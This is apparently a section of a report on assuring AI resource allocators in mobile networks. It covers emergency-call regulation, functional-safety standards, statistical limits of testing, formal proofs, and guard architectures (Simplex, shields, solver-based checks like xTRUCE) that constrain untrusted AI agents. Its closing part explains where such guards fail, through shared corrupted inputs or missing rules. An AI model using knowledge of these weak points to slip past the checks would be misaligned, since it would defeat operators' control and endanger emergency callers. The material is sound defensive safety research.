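Section 9.19 of the FCC's rules requires companies that route 911 calls to emergency centres to certify every year that they take reasonable measures to keep the service reliable. The certification covers auditing circuits for single points of failure, providing backup power at the exchanges that serve emergency centres, and checking that monitoring systems do not all depend on the same links. An exchange that directly serves an emergency centre needs 24 hours of backup power, or 72 if it hosts the equipment that selects the right centre for each call. A company can instead certify that it has taken alternative measures, or explain why a requirement does not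 apply.

A senior company officer signs the certification, and the FCC can request the supporting records. The rule generally excludes an operator that only originates 911 calls and hands them to another company for delivery. Most of an allocator's work happens in that excluded part of the call's route, between the phone and the handover. Even a covered operator could truthfully certify its circuits and batteries while its allocator was switching off cells that callers needed.

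Other FCC rules do cover mobile operators, who must pass on all 911 calls, including those from phones without a subscription, and report large outages. A faulty allocator could block 911 calls and cause an outage that the operator must report, but neither rule requires evidence about the allocator beforehand. In 2024, the FCC's advisory council on communications reliability, known as CSRIC, set up a working group on using AI to make networks more secure and reliable, but CSRIC can only recommend practices.

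British and EU law set a broader duty. Ofcom, the UK regulator, requires providers of voice services to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency organisations. The EU's telecoms code has a similar requirement, which would apply to the operator in the example. In 2024 Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million over a fault that disrupted its emergency call-handling service for about ten and a half hours and caused nearly 14,000 call attempts to fail. Ofcom mainly criticised BT for being badly prepared for such a failure.

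Ofcom can also act on a weakness in a network's design. It fined the mobile operator Three £1.9 million in 2017 because emergency calls from parts of southern England all depended on one data centre. It could in principle take the same approach to an operator whose allocator had permission to remove the last route for emergency calls. Ofcom would need to see the allocator's permissions and the network's layout, but not the allocator's reasoning.

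In Australia, operators must carry emergency calls to the national call centre, and since November 2025 they have also had the network-switching duties described earlier. Optus paid a A$12 million penalty over its 2023 outage. The regulator based the penalty on 2,145 people being unable to reach Triple Zero and on Optus failing to make 369 welfare checks.

After an outage, investigators often look for the reasoning behind a change. The Optus review could reconstruct how a flawed change passed its checks because people had left documents and could answer questions. None of the emergency-call rules requires an AI allocator to leave a comparable record.

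### Schemes for testing AI in telecoms

India has gone further than most countries in writing standards for AI in telecoms. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body of the government's telecoms department, published a standard in 2023 for rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor estimates the risk of bias, chooses metrics and thresholds, and tests the system against them. The standard is voluntary, and a supplier can assess its own system or hire an independent auditor. An allocator could score well on fairness between groups of customers and still misclassify a signalling storm as an idle cell.

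The centre has since worked on a companion standard for robustness in telecom networks, which is more relevant here, and on a common format for recording AI incidents. Nobody can currently say how often AI allocators cause failures, and a shared incident record would help, provided operators recognised and reported them. India's separate mandatory certification of telecom equipment covers matters such as electrical safety, radio emissions and security, and equipment can pass even if the software that directs it makes bad decisions.

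ETSI has been developing a method it calls continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. The assessor turns each requirement into something measurable, collects the measurements automatically, and re-evaluates the system as the evidence changes. This suits an allocator that its supplier retrains every few weeks, because a certificate based on a single test would soon describe an older system. The method depends on choosing the right measurements, though. If the auditor tracks the five-minute average delay, the audit will miss the same late messages that the vehicle-slicing allocator missed.

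ETSI's baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, is mainly about protecting AI from attack. It also encourages designs that make it easy for the people responsible for a system to assess its outputs, for example by making those outputs interpretable. It does not set out how to judge whether an interpretation is correct.

Open RAN certification seems the most relevant, since the allocator may be one of the xApps or rApps described earlier, but its tests mostly establish that commands arrive in the right form and have the expected effect. The O-RAN Alliance approves test centres that issue a certificate and two kinds of badge. The certificate shows that a product follows an interface specification. An interoperability badge shows that products from different suppliers work together across an interface, and an end-to-end badge covers a complete system. These tests are useful to an operator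 that mixes suppliers, but they would probably not have caught the problem in the storm scenario, where every message was valid and the network correctly carried out the energy-saving agent's commands.

### Industrial safety standards

For the factory slice, the starting point is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone opens a guard. It grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous use, the limit on dangerous failures is:

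| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time between them, more than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | About 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | About 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 11,000 years |

Testing a machine for 1,100 years is impossible, so the standard also requires evidence of how engineers built the system. They must trace each safety requirement through the design and the code to a test, and assessors review the work. At the lowest level, the assessor may be a colleague outside the project, but at the highest, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. For conventional software, this is strong evidence of reasoning because the assessor can read the code that makes the decision, but a neural network has no comparable code to read. The standard's software part also advises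 against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though this covers only that technique and is not a general ban on AI.

Whether any of this applies to the allocator depends on how the factory connects its safety devices. Under the black-channel approach described earlier, the network between the devices needs no safety certification. The companion standard IEC 61784-3 limits the rate of undetected communication errors to 1% of the failure rate allowed for the safety function. For SIL 3, that limit is one error per billion hours. The safety protocol in the devices has to meet it even if the allocator behaves badly. If engineers instead relied on the network to deliver a stop command, the whole channel, including the allocator, would have to meet IEC 61508. It is hard to see how a learned allocator could do so today.

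EU machinery law supports the first approach by requiring a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals. The July amendment moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover AI that performs a safety function inside a machine, but will not normally cover an operator's allocator.

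A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, addresses AI and functional safety. It classifies AI by whether it carries out a safety function, helps engineers develop one, affects one from outside, or is separated well enough to have no effect. The factory's allocator belongs in the third category, because a bad allocation can make protective stops more frequent. Suppose a protective stop fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the machine needs one stop a year, a failure is likely about once in 1,000 years. If poor allocation raises that to ten a year, the same safety device is likely to fail about once in 100 years.

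TR 5469 also discusses transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk, but it is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been turning it into a specification, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. An assessor would still have to decide how much explanation is enough for a particular system.

The factory's owner can also consult government advice. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the UK and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to find out where suppliers have embedded AI, test it before connecting it to live equipment, keep people responsible for safety and be able to run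 without the AI. They warn against using language models to make safety decisions, and list poor explainability as a risk because it makes faults harder to diagnose.

This advice is sensible but voluntary, and it assumes that the owner controls the AI. In the example, the AI belongs to the mobile operator. The factory could use its contract to ask for test results, advance notice of changes or a record of the allocator's decisions. Otherwise, it has no clear right to them.

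### How aviation treats reasoning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out much more specific expectations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, such as software that suggests a diversion airport to a pilot. The paper sets explainability objectives that an applicant has to meet, which differ depending on who the explanation is for.

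Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand the system during development and after an incident. For them, the applicant identifies what needs explaining and documents the methods used to explain it. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output, monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within specified limits, and record the data investigators would need to explain its behaviour later. Pilots and other users instead need a clear, relevant explanation when they can act on it, with no more detail than the task requires.

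Much of this would transfer to the allocator. During the signalling storm, a monitor that compared the connection counters with their range in training should have detected that the cell was outside known conditions, however high the agent's confidence that the cell was idle. A record kept for investigators could have preserved the agent's classification of the cell. Neither measure depends on the AI's account of itself being true. A confidence figure needs more care, because the agent's stated confidence in the storm experiment was badly wrong even when its decisions were right.

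The objectives for users transfer less well. A pilot can read one suggestion and reject it, but nobody can read and reject every change by an allocator that acts once a minute across thousands of cells. Explanations would still help an engineer who reviewed a sample of changes, or only those above a certain size.

EASA's paper is guidance, and it does not settle how to certify AI that acts without human supervision, the closest counterpart to this allocator. In late 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act also requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Aviation has a further advantage over telecoms because an independent authority already approves aircraft systems before they fly and can receive the evidence.

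| Regime | Does it cover the allocator? | Main evidence | Who checks | Evidence of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | If high-risk: tests, documentation, logs | The supplier | General logic, but little on single decisions |
| US 911 certification | Rarely | Circuits, backup power, monitoring | A company officer; the FCC can inspect | None |
| EU, UK and Australian emergency-call duties | Yes, through the operator | Working access to emergency services | National regulators, mostly after a failure | None required in advance |
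| Indian AI standards | If the supplier volunteers | Fairness and robustness tests | The supplier or an auditor | Little |
| ETSI AI testing and security | If the supplier volunteers | Continuous measurements, security controls | Depends on the scheme | Some encouragement of interpretable outputs |
| Open RAN certification | Its interfaces only | Conformance and interoperability tests | Approved test centres | None |
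| IEC 61508 | Only if a safety function relies on the network | Failure rates, design and test records | Assessors, more independent at higher levels | Strong for readable code, weak for learned software |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Indirectly, through the factory | Testing, oversight, a fallback | The factory's owner | Recommended, without a test |
| EASA objectives | No, aviation only | Assurance of training, input limits, records | EASA | Yes, with specific objectives |

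## How much can testing an allocator's decisions prove?

Most of the rules that could apply to an allocator either require test results or assess the operator by what happens in service. At best, tests or service can produce a long record without failures. Such a record is evidence, but it supports a much weaker claim than one might expect, and the claim weakens further when the network or the software changes.

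### The rule of three

Suppose an allocator makes $n$ independent decisions, and each has the same probability $q$ of causing a failure, such as a blocked emergency call. The chance that all $n$ succeed is $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $q$:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

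If an allocator makes $n$ test decisions with no failures, the rule of three gives $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

If all of T-Mobile's 11,000 World Cup adjustments had been flawless, which the company does not say, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,700. That bound assumes that the adjustments succeed or fail independently, but adjustments made for the same crowd share a forecast, among other things. In the extreme case, if all the adjustments at an event succeed or fail together, the record contains 12 trials instead of 11,000, and the bound rises to 22%.

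The same arithmetic works in hours for a system that runs continuously.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free time with one copy | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour (the limit for SIL 1) | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million per hour (the limit for SIL 3) | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 340,000 years | 34 years |

A large operator has thousands of cells, so it can accumulate test hours quickly, but it also needs a lower failure rate in each cell. If each cell failed once every 100,000 hours on average, a network of 10,000 cells would have a failure every ten hours. To show that the whole network has fewer than one failure a year, the operator needs to run it for about three years without a failure.

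These figures also assume that somebody notices every failure, which Optus did not. The level of detail in the log matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a self-driving car must intervene. It shows that if the log records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An allocator's log would similarly need to separate leaving an unneeded carrier on, which wastes power, from switching off a needed one.

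### The infeasibility results of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical software. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

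Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure data of each of six programs. On these trends, the last bug that engineers had to fix to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

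$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000. Part of the reason is that software can contain many faults that each appear very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Standards and regulators have partly accepted the point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act). Any further reduction in risk had to come from the plant's other safety mechanisms. About 30,000 tests without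 a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Simulation, digital twins and stress tests

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that make infrequent decisions but that engineers can test quickly, and some allocators now fit it. An allocator that acts once a minute makes 180 billion decisions in three billion hours. If a simulator can test each decision in a tenth of a second, one computer would need 570 years to test them all, and 1,000 computers would need about seven months. An agent that reasons for 30 seconds per decision would not fit the exception, because the same 1,000 computers would need about 170 years.

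With enough computing power, the main limit on what testing can prove is how well the tests represent reality, not how many are run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that long simulated tests had become feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each result now limited how much dependability could be claimed. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a digital twin omits some condition that would make the allocator fail. If the certifier cautiously counts that 5% as failure, no number of simulated successes can raise confidence above 95%.

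A twin is especially useful for testing because it can produce rare events on demand. A live network might have one signalling storm a year, but a twin can simulate 10,000 without harming a caller. The results would prove little if the twin modelled data traffic but not the control channels, because it would then leave out the same information that was missing when the agent mistook a storm for an idle cell.

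Testbeds with real radio software catch some errors that a simulator misses. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) describes several trials in which learned slice allocators controlled working 5G software. It recommends evaluating both how well the policy has learned and the complete control loop, including its delay, how often it acts and how much signalling it adds.

Stress tests are less informative for software than for structures. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so engineers can test it beyond its normal load and infer a safety margin. Software lacks this continuity, and Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing more as a way to find bugs than to measure reliability. An allocator could handle three times the normal data traffic perfectly and still fail in a signalling storm, when the measured load drops to 2%.

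### What other evidence adds

A certifier rarely knows nothing about a system before testing it. Let $\theta$ be the prior probability that the allocator is sound, meaning that it never fails in the conditions of interest, and let $q$ be its failure rate if it is not. A sound allocator passes $n$ tests with certainty and an unsound one with probability $(1-q)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is sound after $n$ successes is

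$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

As an illustration, if $q=0.0001$ and $n=10{,}000$, an unsound allocator would pass all the tests 37% of the time. If the allocator passes them all, a certifier who began at $\theta=0.5$ would be 73% confident that it is sound, and one who began at 0.9 would be 96% confident. To reach 96% by testing alone, the first certifier would need the allocator to pass about 22,000 more tests without a failure.

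The result depends heavily on $q$. If an unsound allocator failed only once in a million decisions, the same 10,000 tests would raise the first certifier's confidence from 50% to 50.2%. When failures are very rare, the certifier's conclusion depends almost entirely on their starting belief.

Design reviews, proofs and perhaps evidence of reasoning could justify a higher $\theta$, but the formula does not determine how much weight to give any of them. A supplier's past success provides only limited support. If $n$ earlier products all turned out sound and the certifier had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is sound at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 86% after five successes.

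The simple formula also requires a value for $q$ that nobody knows. Conservative Bayesian inference removes this guess. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many probability distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that, for a claimed failure rate of at most $p$ (above $\varepsilon$) and no failures in $n$ trials, the lowest confidence is

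$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the worst case, all the doubt lies just above $p$, because tests are least likely to detect a system that only just misses the target. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the result matches the simple formula with $q=p$. The 73% and 96% can therefore also be read as cautious confidence levels that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

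Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. The conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Using the method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

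Conservative assumptions can also increase the number of tests required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many tests would give 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of failure rate, the worst case requires between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the first total rises to about 9,200 and the second to between 52,000 and 63,000. With some starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

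All these calculations treat tests as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds, surprisingly, that if the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successes accumulate. This can happen because a slightly substandard system would also produce a very long run without failures if its successes came in long streaks.

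### When the software or the network changes

Test results apply only to the version of the allocator that was tested. An allocator that acts once a minute makes 43,200 decisions in 30 days. If its supplier retrains it every month and the certifier restarts the count each time, a month without failures in one cell shows only that it fails less often than about once every ten days.

Starting again after each update may be too strict, since most updates are improvements. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record an assessor can keep. Their example was a car whose earlier version had driven the 69 million clean miles needed in the 90% case.

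| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Just 1% of doubt requires more than a quarter of the original testing. At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version. A trend of steady improvement is not sufficient evidence either, because one bad update can reverse it, and the reversal will not be visible until failures appear.

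The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to a new place, so a record from stadium crowds is weak evidence about performance in a factory. Even in one place, the record mostly covers common conditions. If an allocator has made 10,000 decisions without a failure, but only 10 of them during signalling storms, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 1 in 3,300, while the upper bound on its failure rate in storms is 26%. If a change in the network made storms more common, the same 10,000 successes would be much weaker evidence that the allocator is reliable.

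Aviation researchers Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) state in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that any performance guarantee on new data holds only if the inputs match the distribution identified during development. The input monitoring that EASA asks for can partly check this match in service.

### Proving that a policy obeys a rule

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those that no test has tried. A small invented policy shows how this works. It reserves resource blocks for an ambulance slice according to the cell's load $x$, which runs from 0 to 1:

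$$\text{blocks}=20+10\,h_1-15\,h_2,\qquad h_1=\max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,x-0.2)$$

The rule to prove is that the reserve never falls below 10 blocks.

1. Over the full range of loads, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.8.
2. Taking the worst value of each separately gives a minimum of $20+0-12=8$. The proof fails, although the true minimum is 18, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot take those values at the same load.
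3. Splitting the range helps. For loads up to 0.5 the minimum is $20+0-4.5=15.5$, and for loads above 0.5 it is $20+5-12=13$.
4. Both exceed 10, so the rule holds for every possible load.

Two pieces were enough for one input, but with 20 inputs, cutting each range in half creates more than a million. This is why exact proofs take so much computation for large networks.

Training a controller to be easy to verify can reduce the difficulty. *Canopy* (2024) does this for congestion control, which decides how much data a sender may have in transit. During training, a verifier measures how far the neural network is from provably obeying a desired rule, and the training uses that measurement to reduce the distance. The result is a controller and a certificate that it obeys the rule. The proof covers whole ranges of network conditions, but the controller has only one output, the amount of data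 to allow, so the problem is much smaller than dividing a cell among several slices.

Proofs for allocators are less advanced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers have done more to verify simplified models of xApps than the neural policies themselves. A sequence of decisions is especially hard to verify because each one changes the conditions for the next. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists more general guidance in a 2023 ISO/IEC standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

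Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, consider formal tools too slow and propose a faster check. Their allocator divides capacity among three slices every 250 milliseconds. A separate program, built from decision trees, infers which slice a user belongs to from the user's traffic measurements. A wrong answer may mean that the allocator is treating the user differently from others in the same slice, or that conditions have drifted. On data from the Colosseum emulator, partly supplemented with synthetic samples, the program was right 82% of the time for an allocator tuned for broadband and 91% for one tuned for low delay. If it checked one user per decision at 91% accuracy, it would be wrong about 31,000 times a day, so it could help engineers spot a pattern but could not prove anything about a single decision.

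A supplier can repeat a proof automatically after each retraining, which makes proofs more durable than test records. But a proof concerns a mathematical description of the allocator and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed, so it cannot show that the proven rule is right or that the inputs mean what the designers thought. If a supplier had proved that its energy-saving agent switches off a carrier only when a cell is using less than 5% of its blocks, the agent would have obeyed that rule throughout the signalling storm.

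## Can fixed limits on the allocator make its reasoning irrelevant?

Tests and proofs are both meant to show that the allocator itself is dependable. A certifier could instead leave the allocator uncertified and certify a guard, a much simpler program that blocks dangerous commands before they reach the network. If the guard works, the allocator's reasoning doesn't matter, because its worst decisions never take effect. Factories already use this approach, with safety devices that stop a machine whatever the network does. A mobile network has no equivalent of stopping, so guarding it is harder.

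### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It works as follows:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the command would lead to.
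3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

The monitor has to act before the system becomes unsafe. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains no dangerous outcomes, from a smaller recovery region inside it, where the backup can always keep the system safe. Suppose a sleeping cell takes two minutes to restart. If its neighbours are 99% full and traffic is rising, every call still gets through, but the network has already left the recovery region because the extra capacity will arrive too late.

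Engineers verify the monitor and the backup in advance but not the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that some people see this as a way to certify advanced controllers that could never meet current standards themselves.

### A guard for a network

A guard for a network allocator could enforce four rules.

| Rule | Error it blocks | What the guard needs |
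|---|---|---|
| A capacity floor for emergency and control traffic | Cutting a vital slice too far | The slice's real needs |
| No switching off the last cell that covers an area | Leaving callers without a network | A correct map of working cells |
| A limit on change per cycle | A sudden, large mistake | The setting now in force |
| Automatic rollback | Harm that appears only after a change | A measurement that reveals the harm |

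Suppose a cell has 100 blocks to share among three slices. The ambulance and factory slices must each keep at least 20, and no slice may gain or lose more than 10 in one cycle. During a football match, the allocator proposes giving most of the blocks to the crowd's slice.

| Slice | Now | Proposed | Permitted range | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 30 | 8 | 20 to 40 | 20 |
| Factory | 25 | 22 | 20 to 35 | 25 |
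| Public | 45 | 70 | 35 to 55 | 55 |

The proposal puts the ambulance share below its floor and changes both the ambulance and public shares too fast. A strict guard would reject it and keep the present split. A shield, a common kind of guard in reinforcement learning, can instead substitute the closest permitted split. Here that is 20, 25 and 55, which has the smallest sum of squared differences from the proposal.

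The guard can do this without an explanation of why the allocator proposed the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a similar example, recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action. A certifier could use such a log to see how often the guard intervenes.

### How high should the floor be?

The example assumed that 20 blocks were enough for the ambulances. In practice, engineers have to calculate the floor, and average demand is a poor guide because messages arrive in bursts.

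*Martingale-Based Resource Partitioning Bounds for URLLC and eMBB Network Slicing in 5G* (Li, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that applies a standard theorem about martingales to the queue of waiting data. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The theorem limits the chance that a martingale that never goes negative will ever climb far above its starting point.

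Let $A$ be the number of bits that arrive in a slot and $S$ the number that the slice's blocks can carry. The method finds the largest positive $\theta$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta(A-S)}\right]\le 1$$

The chance that data waits more than $d$ slots is then limited by

$$\Pr(\text{delay}>d)\le\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta S}\right]\right)^{d}$$

Adding blocks raises $S$ and lowers the bound, so the floor is the smallest number of blocks that brings the bound below the target.

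Li and colleagues applied this to a cell with 50 blocks and half-millisecond slots. An urgent slice had ten users, each active in a fifth of the slots and sending 800 bits in each active slot. The target was at most a one-in-a-million chance of waiting more than four slots (2 milliseconds). With 20 blocks, the expectation in the second formula is about 0.031, and its fourth power is just under one in a million. A broadband slice needed 25 blocks to meet its own target, so both floors fitted within the 50 blocks. An older bound required 63 blocks for the same two slices. If the floors do not fit, the method returns "Not Certified", which means that it cannot prove the service adequate, though the service may still be adequate.

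The calculation assumes that arrivals are independent of radio conditions, that both are independent from one slot to the next, and that users become active independently of each other. Under these assumptions, all ten users are active at once in about one slot in ten million. But after a serious accident, they might all become active and stay active. They would then send 8,000 bits per slot, while 20 blocks carry about 5,800 on average, so the queue would exceed the four-slot limit in about 6 milliseconds. Li and colleagues leave traffic and radio conditions that are correlated over time to future work.

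An operator can also base the floor on measured traffic, as *MAREA* does (Adamuz-Hinojosa, Zanzi and colleagues, 2025). It replaces an earlier, cautious model with martingale-based estimates that leave room for more services in the same cell. The new estimates are more accurate but "no longer conservative", so the true risk can be slightly higher than calculated. The paper suggests that operators choose between the two models according to their business needs. A certifier would have good reason to insist on the cautious model for an emergency slice. A faster loop in the same system monitors the queues and can temporarily raise a floor when traffic is abnormal.

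### What guards achieve and what they cost

Early slicing guards closely followed the Simplex pattern. In *OnSlicing* (2021), a learned policy that was penalised for breaking service guarantees still broke them more than 30% of the time while learning online, whereas a baseline policy never did. The system therefore switched to the baseline whenever it predicted a violation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) reports that such switching cut violations from as much as 15% to about 1% but used more resources.

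*Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off more precisely. In the simulated cell, six urgent users and eight broadband users shared 24 blocks. Learned policies proposed an assignment every 10 milliseconds. A fixed algorithm then checked whether each urgent user would get enough capacity, with margins for errors in the traffic and channel forecasts. If not, the algorithm moved up to two blocks from the broadband users.

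Switching on this safety layer reduced the share of urgent packets that missed their 5-millisecond deadline from 7.06% to 2.64%, and lowered broadband throughput by 7.9%. In a separate comparison, the complete system missed 1.35% of deadlines, while two fixed schedulers missed 3.73%. These are good results for a learned allocator, but the target was only to keep misses below 5%, which is far looser than the industrial requirements described earlier. Even when the check is passed, a user can have up to a 10.1% chance of getting less than the required rate at that moment.

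Some guards are too complex to verify. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) reduced latency violations by up to 93% compared with other learned methods, while using more capacity than an unconstrained learner. Its safety layer predicts the delay a proposed split would cause and, if that is too long, substitutes the nearest split it predicts to be acceptable. But the predictor is itself a learned model, with a typical error of about 4.4 milliseconds, and the strictest limit tested was 5 milliseconds. The guard performed relatively worse under a tighter limit. A certifier would have to assess a second AI model, which the Simplex approach was meant to avoid.

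Rollback seems to sacrifice less performance. When Al-Chaab and colleagues removed either of two safeguards from SlicePlanner, violations in the low-latency slice rose from 6.8% to between 11% and 12%. The complete version, with feasibility checks and rollback, also had the highest throughput. However, rollback begins only after a change has done measurable harm, and it may not restore service immediately, as AT&T found after removing its faulty equipment.

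### Language models with a solver

A language model can be left out of the final calculation. Sudhakara and Rajak (2025), in *Constrained Network Slice Assignment via Large Language Models*, had three Claude models assign service requests to slices. The models produced sensible drafts but sometimes broke capacity or delay limits. In a second design, the model only identified which requests were alike, and a solver made the assignments. A solver is a program that searches for the best answer within stated constraints, so any solution it found respected the limits. The tests were small and the models are now old, so current models may make far fewer such errors, but the solver's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

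*Optimization-as-a-Service via Multi-Agent Large Language Model for Radio Access Networks* (2026) uses a similar division of labour, in which language-model agents decide what to optimise and a solver computes the blocks. In *Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an operator's goals into structured policies, which fixed programs carry out.

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete design of this kind, a guard that treats every agent proposal as untrusted. Agents can only request targets, such as a data rate or an energy cap. A solver then chooses the network's settings within physical limits and the operator's rules, which include a minimum data rate for protected users and limits on how fast power, block shares and cell states can change. If the targets conflict, the solver relaxes the least important first, but it never relaxes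 the rules.

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells and corrupted the agents' requests to varying degrees, up to complete nonsense. Protected users never fell below their minimum rate. A simpler guard that enforced only physical limits, such as maximum power, left at least one protected user below that rate in 65% to 92% of cycles. In a trial with real radio equipment, 58 of 540 calculations missed their 100-millisecond deadline. Each time, the system used another setting that it had checked against the rules.

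The solver also reports which targets it missed and which limits were responsible. With this feedback, an agent running ChatGPT-5.6 corrected an impossible request after one round, and one running Claude Sonnet 5 did so within three. Bad reasoning by the agents could still waste capacity or disappoint ordinary users, but in these tests it could not take away the protected minimum.

### Where a guard can fail

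All of these guarantees depend on the guard having accurate information about the network. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that shares corrupted inputs with the planner it supervises can repeat the planner's error. In the signalling storm, a guard that measured demand by block use would also have treated the overloaded cell as idle. A ban on switching off the last cell fails if the map wrongly lists a neighbouring cell as working, or if the caller's phone cannot use that neighbour. The certifier therefore has to check the guard's telemetry too.

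Forecasts can fail when they matter most. Hussain and colleagues used a traffic margin meant to cover demand in 90% of intervals. It met that target overall, but at the start of a burst it covered demand in only 72% of intervals.

The rules can also omit a hazard. A shield shows only that commands comply with its fixed list of rules, as *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) points out about one design for Open RAN. In the xTRUCE tests, the physical-limits guard complied perfectly with its list while protected users lost service. Closing the Optus gateway would not have broken a capacity floor, switched off a cell or changed a slice's share. Only a rollback rule tied to the completion rate for emergency calls in each region could have caught the closure.

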